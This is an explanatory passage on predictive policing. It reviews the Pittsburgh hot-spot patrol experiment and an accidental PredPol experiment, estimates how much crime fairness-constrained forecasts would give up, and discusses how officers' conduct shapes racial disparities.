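*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) provides stronger evidence that patrols in forecast cells prevent crime. The researchers split each of Pittsburgh's six police zones in half. For a year from November 2017, they forecast weekly hot spots in both halves but gave officers the forecasts for only one half at a time, alternating between the two.

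At any time, officers were assigned 36 cells to patrol, each 500 feet across and together covering about 0.5% of the city. Half were chronic hot spots, which the researchers chose by counting serious violent crimes over the previous year. The other half were temporary hot spots, where a neural network predicted that crime would rise above its usual level. Officers spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each cell. Cells in the half of each zone without assigned patrols received about two proactive patrols a week, compared with 13 in the assigned cells.

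| | Serious violent crimes without the extra patrols | Crimes prevented | Reduction | Share of the city covered over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots | about 80 | 19 | 24% | 1.8% |
| Temporary hot spots | about 15 | 5 | 33% | 9.0% |
| All hot spots | about 95 | 24 | 25% | – |

The 24 crimes were 1.6% of the city's total. The researchers found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere, and crime in adjacent cells was 8.6% lower in the areas with extra patrols. They value the prevented crimes at $3.4 million and put the cost of the patrols at less than $300,000.

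The counts of 95 and 71 crimes are small. If crimes occurred independently, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 24 about 6% of the time. The researchers found a clearly significant effect when they related crime to the number of patrols, but officers partly decided that number themselves. The reduction of five crimes in temporary hot spots could easily be due to chance.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues included temporary hot spots in the experiment to make policing fairer, by spreading protection over more of the city instead of sending officers to the same few commercial areas every week. On past data, the share of serious violence that fell in the flagged cells was about 1.5 percentage points lower with a mix of temporary and chronic hot spots than with chronic hot spots alone. In a year with about 1,460 such crimes, about 22 more would fall outside the patrolled cells. If patrols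 would have prevented a quarter of those, the city would have five or six more serious violent crimes a year but would get much wider coverage.

Wider coverage does not guarantee racial parity, and the researchers don't report patrol per resident for each group. They do report 25 fewer non-White victims in the patrolled hot spots, a drop of about 40%. Moving patrols away from those hot spots to equalise the burden of policing could remove some of that protection.

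### An accidental experiment with PredPol

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes an unplanned test of PredPol in a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the police department added residential and commercial burglary to the list of crimes used for its daytime forecasts. Officers then received cells chosen using the longer list, but the software kept computing the cells it would have chosen using the old list, without showing them to police.

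Jabri compared cells on the old list before the change, when officers received that list, with cells on it after the change, when they did not. The analysis adjusts for each cell's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and whether it also appeared on the new list, so it compares places with similar predicted risk, some of which police had instructions to patrol.

Flagging a cell reduced serious crime by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 cells per shift, or about 30% of the flagged cells' average of 9.3. The margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly six incidents. Including the eight surrounding cells, the reduction was 4.8, so the patrols did not simply move crime into neighboring cells. The department did not track its cars, so Jabri could not tell how long officers spent in each cell.

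By these figures, if patrols in Los Angeles prevented 30% of the crime in the flagged cells and had a similar effect nearby, crime in Southwest would have fallen by a little over 2%, much less than 7.4%.

Racial disparities widened in some kinds of arrest. For aggravated assault and robbery, the estimates per 1,000 cells, including the surrounding ones, were as follows:

| | Arrests expected without the forecast | Change when police received it |
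|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1.9 | +0.5, not statistically significant |
| White people | 0.9 | −0.6, statistically significant |

The difference between the two proportional changes was statistically significant, but it arose mainly because police arrested fewer White people. The data don't clearly show that they arrested more Black people. Jabri considers the pattern consistent with unequal enforcement, but patrols may also have deterred White offenders more than Black offenders.

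Traffic arrests are more worrying. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, traffic arrests of Black people rose, and they rose significantly more than those of White people. Officers have a lot of discretion over whom to stop on the road, so extra patrols can easily lead to extra stops. Property-crime arrests fell in both groups, with no clear difference between them. Jabri tested several kinds of arrest, and the traffic result was only just significant, so it needs confirmation in other cities.

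This does not contradict the Los Angeles study, which compared an algorithm's map with an analyst's. Officers were sent to the marked cells on both maps, whereas Jabri compared marked cells with unmarked ones. The algorithm's map may be no worse than the analyst's even if patrols in the marked cells on either map affect Black and White people differently.

### What a loss of PAI means for crime prevented

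No published trial appears to have sent police to a fairness-constrained set of cells on some days and an unconstrained set on others. The field studies still allow a rough estimate. The share of a city's crime that patrols prevent in flagged cells is

share prevented = e × PAI × (a/A)

where a/A is the share of the city's area that police flag and e is the share of crime in those cells that patrols prevent. The last two terms multiply to give the hit rate.

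Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and flags 0.5% of its area. Suppose also that the neutral model has a PAI of 10 and that patrols prevent 25% of the crime in flagged cells. The table takes the smallest and largest relative losses from Indianapolis and applies them to this city.

| | PAI | Crimes in flagged cells without patrols | Crimes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 10 | 500 | 125 |
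| Fair model, smallest loss | 7.7 | 385 | 96 |
| Fair model, largest loss | 2.9 | 145 | 36 |

Parity would lead to between 29 and 89 additional crimes a year, or 0.3–0.9% of the city's total. An increase of 89 would cancel most of the patrols' effect but barely change the overall crime rate, because the flagged cells contain only 5% of crime. Many residents might accept the additional crimes in exchange for a fairer distribution of patrols if they were burglaries, but might not if they were shootings.

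The calculation assumes that patrols are equally effective in the cells the city gives up and the cells that replace them. Data from Pittsburgh allow a rough check. Temporary hot spots there had 81% less crime than chronic ones, and patrols in them prevented 74% fewer crimes, so the number of crimes prevented was almost proportional to the amount of crime.

The loss would be smaller if patrols worked better in the replacement cells than in the original ones. They would have to prevent 1.3 times as large a share of crime in the replacement cells to cancel the smallest Indianapolis loss, and 3.4 times as large a share to cancel the largest. In Pittsburgh, the reduction in temporary hot spots was 1.4 times that in chronic ones. That would be enough to cancel the smallest loss, but the difference may not be real, because only five crimes were prevented in the temporary hot spots.

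Successful patrols also make the forecast look less accurate. Suppose a neutral model's cells would have 100 crimes without patrols, and a fairer set of cells would have 77. If police patrol the neutral model's cells and prevent 25 crimes, they will record 75 crimes there and 77 in the fairer set. The city might conclude that choosing the fairer set doesn't reduce accuracy, even though it would give patrols 23% fewer crimes to target.

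In Southwest Los Angeles, the model's cells contained 4.7% of crime on days when officers did not have its map and 3.9% on days when they did. The difference is only eight crimes and may be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. A city can keep patrols from affecting the results by withholding the map on randomly chosen days and scoring the forecast only on those days.

### How much of the harm comes from officers' conduct?

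David Weisburd, who helped develop hot spots policing in the late 1980s, argues in *Does Hot Spots Policing Inevitably Lead to Unfair and Abusive Police Practices* (2016) that the harm comes mainly from what police do at hot spots, and that targeting small places can reduce it. Even in Seattle's supposedly bad neighbourhoods, most streets had little or no crime. Concentrating police on the few dangerous streets could therefore spare most residents of those neighbourhoods from extra policing.

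New York shows how badly concentrated policing can go wrong. Officers there made almost 700,000 stops in 2011, mostly of young, poor people from minorities. Over half of the stops on street segments took place on just 1% of the segments. The stops were associated with less crime nearby, but a federal court ruled that police had carried them out unconstitutionally.

Pittsburgh's police also concentrated on small places, but their policy was to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. In over 24,000 hot spot patrols, officers made four arrests during a patrol or in the half-hour after it. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Fitzpatrick and colleagues believe that officers' conduct may be the most important influence on whether a forecasting programme helps or harms a community.

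The contrast suggests that officers' conduct on patrol matters a great deal, but it is not a controlled comparison. The Pittsburgh programme was very small, and its count of arrests leaves out stops and searches. A proper test would vary both which cells are patrolled and what officers are told to do there.

Suppose police make 90 patrols a week in Black neighbourhoods and 30 in White neighbourhoods of the same size, and average one stop per patrol.

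| Policy | Stops in Black neighbourhoods | Stops in White neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Current patrols and conduct | 90 | 30 |
| Equal patrols, same conduct | 60 | 60 |
| Same patrols, one stop for every three patrols | 30 | 10 |

The last policy results in the fewest stops for residents of Black neighbourhoods and moves no patrols out of the most dangerous cells. These residents still experience three times as many stops as residents of White neighbourhoods. Someone who wants to reduce stops in Black neighbourhoods would choose this policy, but someone who objects to the inequality itself would choose the second.

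Police may be able to make fewer stops without preventing less crime. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which community-oriented and problem-solving methods at hot spots reduced crime more than enforcement did. In their own experiment, foot patrols were associated with less violence, but car patrols were not. Officers chose whether to patrol on foot or by car, so other differences between the patrols may explain some of the difference in results.

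The effect of patrols on residents' views of police is less clear. Weisburd describes a randomised experiment in Illinois in which intensive patrols and problem-solving at hot spots initially made residents see police as less legitimate. This effect soon faded, and residents did not report more abuse than those in comparison areas. But a survey of everyone on a street may miss the experience of the few people whom police repeatedly stop.

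A department can check which cells are on its map more easily than it can check how officers behave there. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, officers had instructions to patrol the flagged cells as they normally would, so they may have carried existing habits into the new locations. Distributing patrols equally would not correct those habits.
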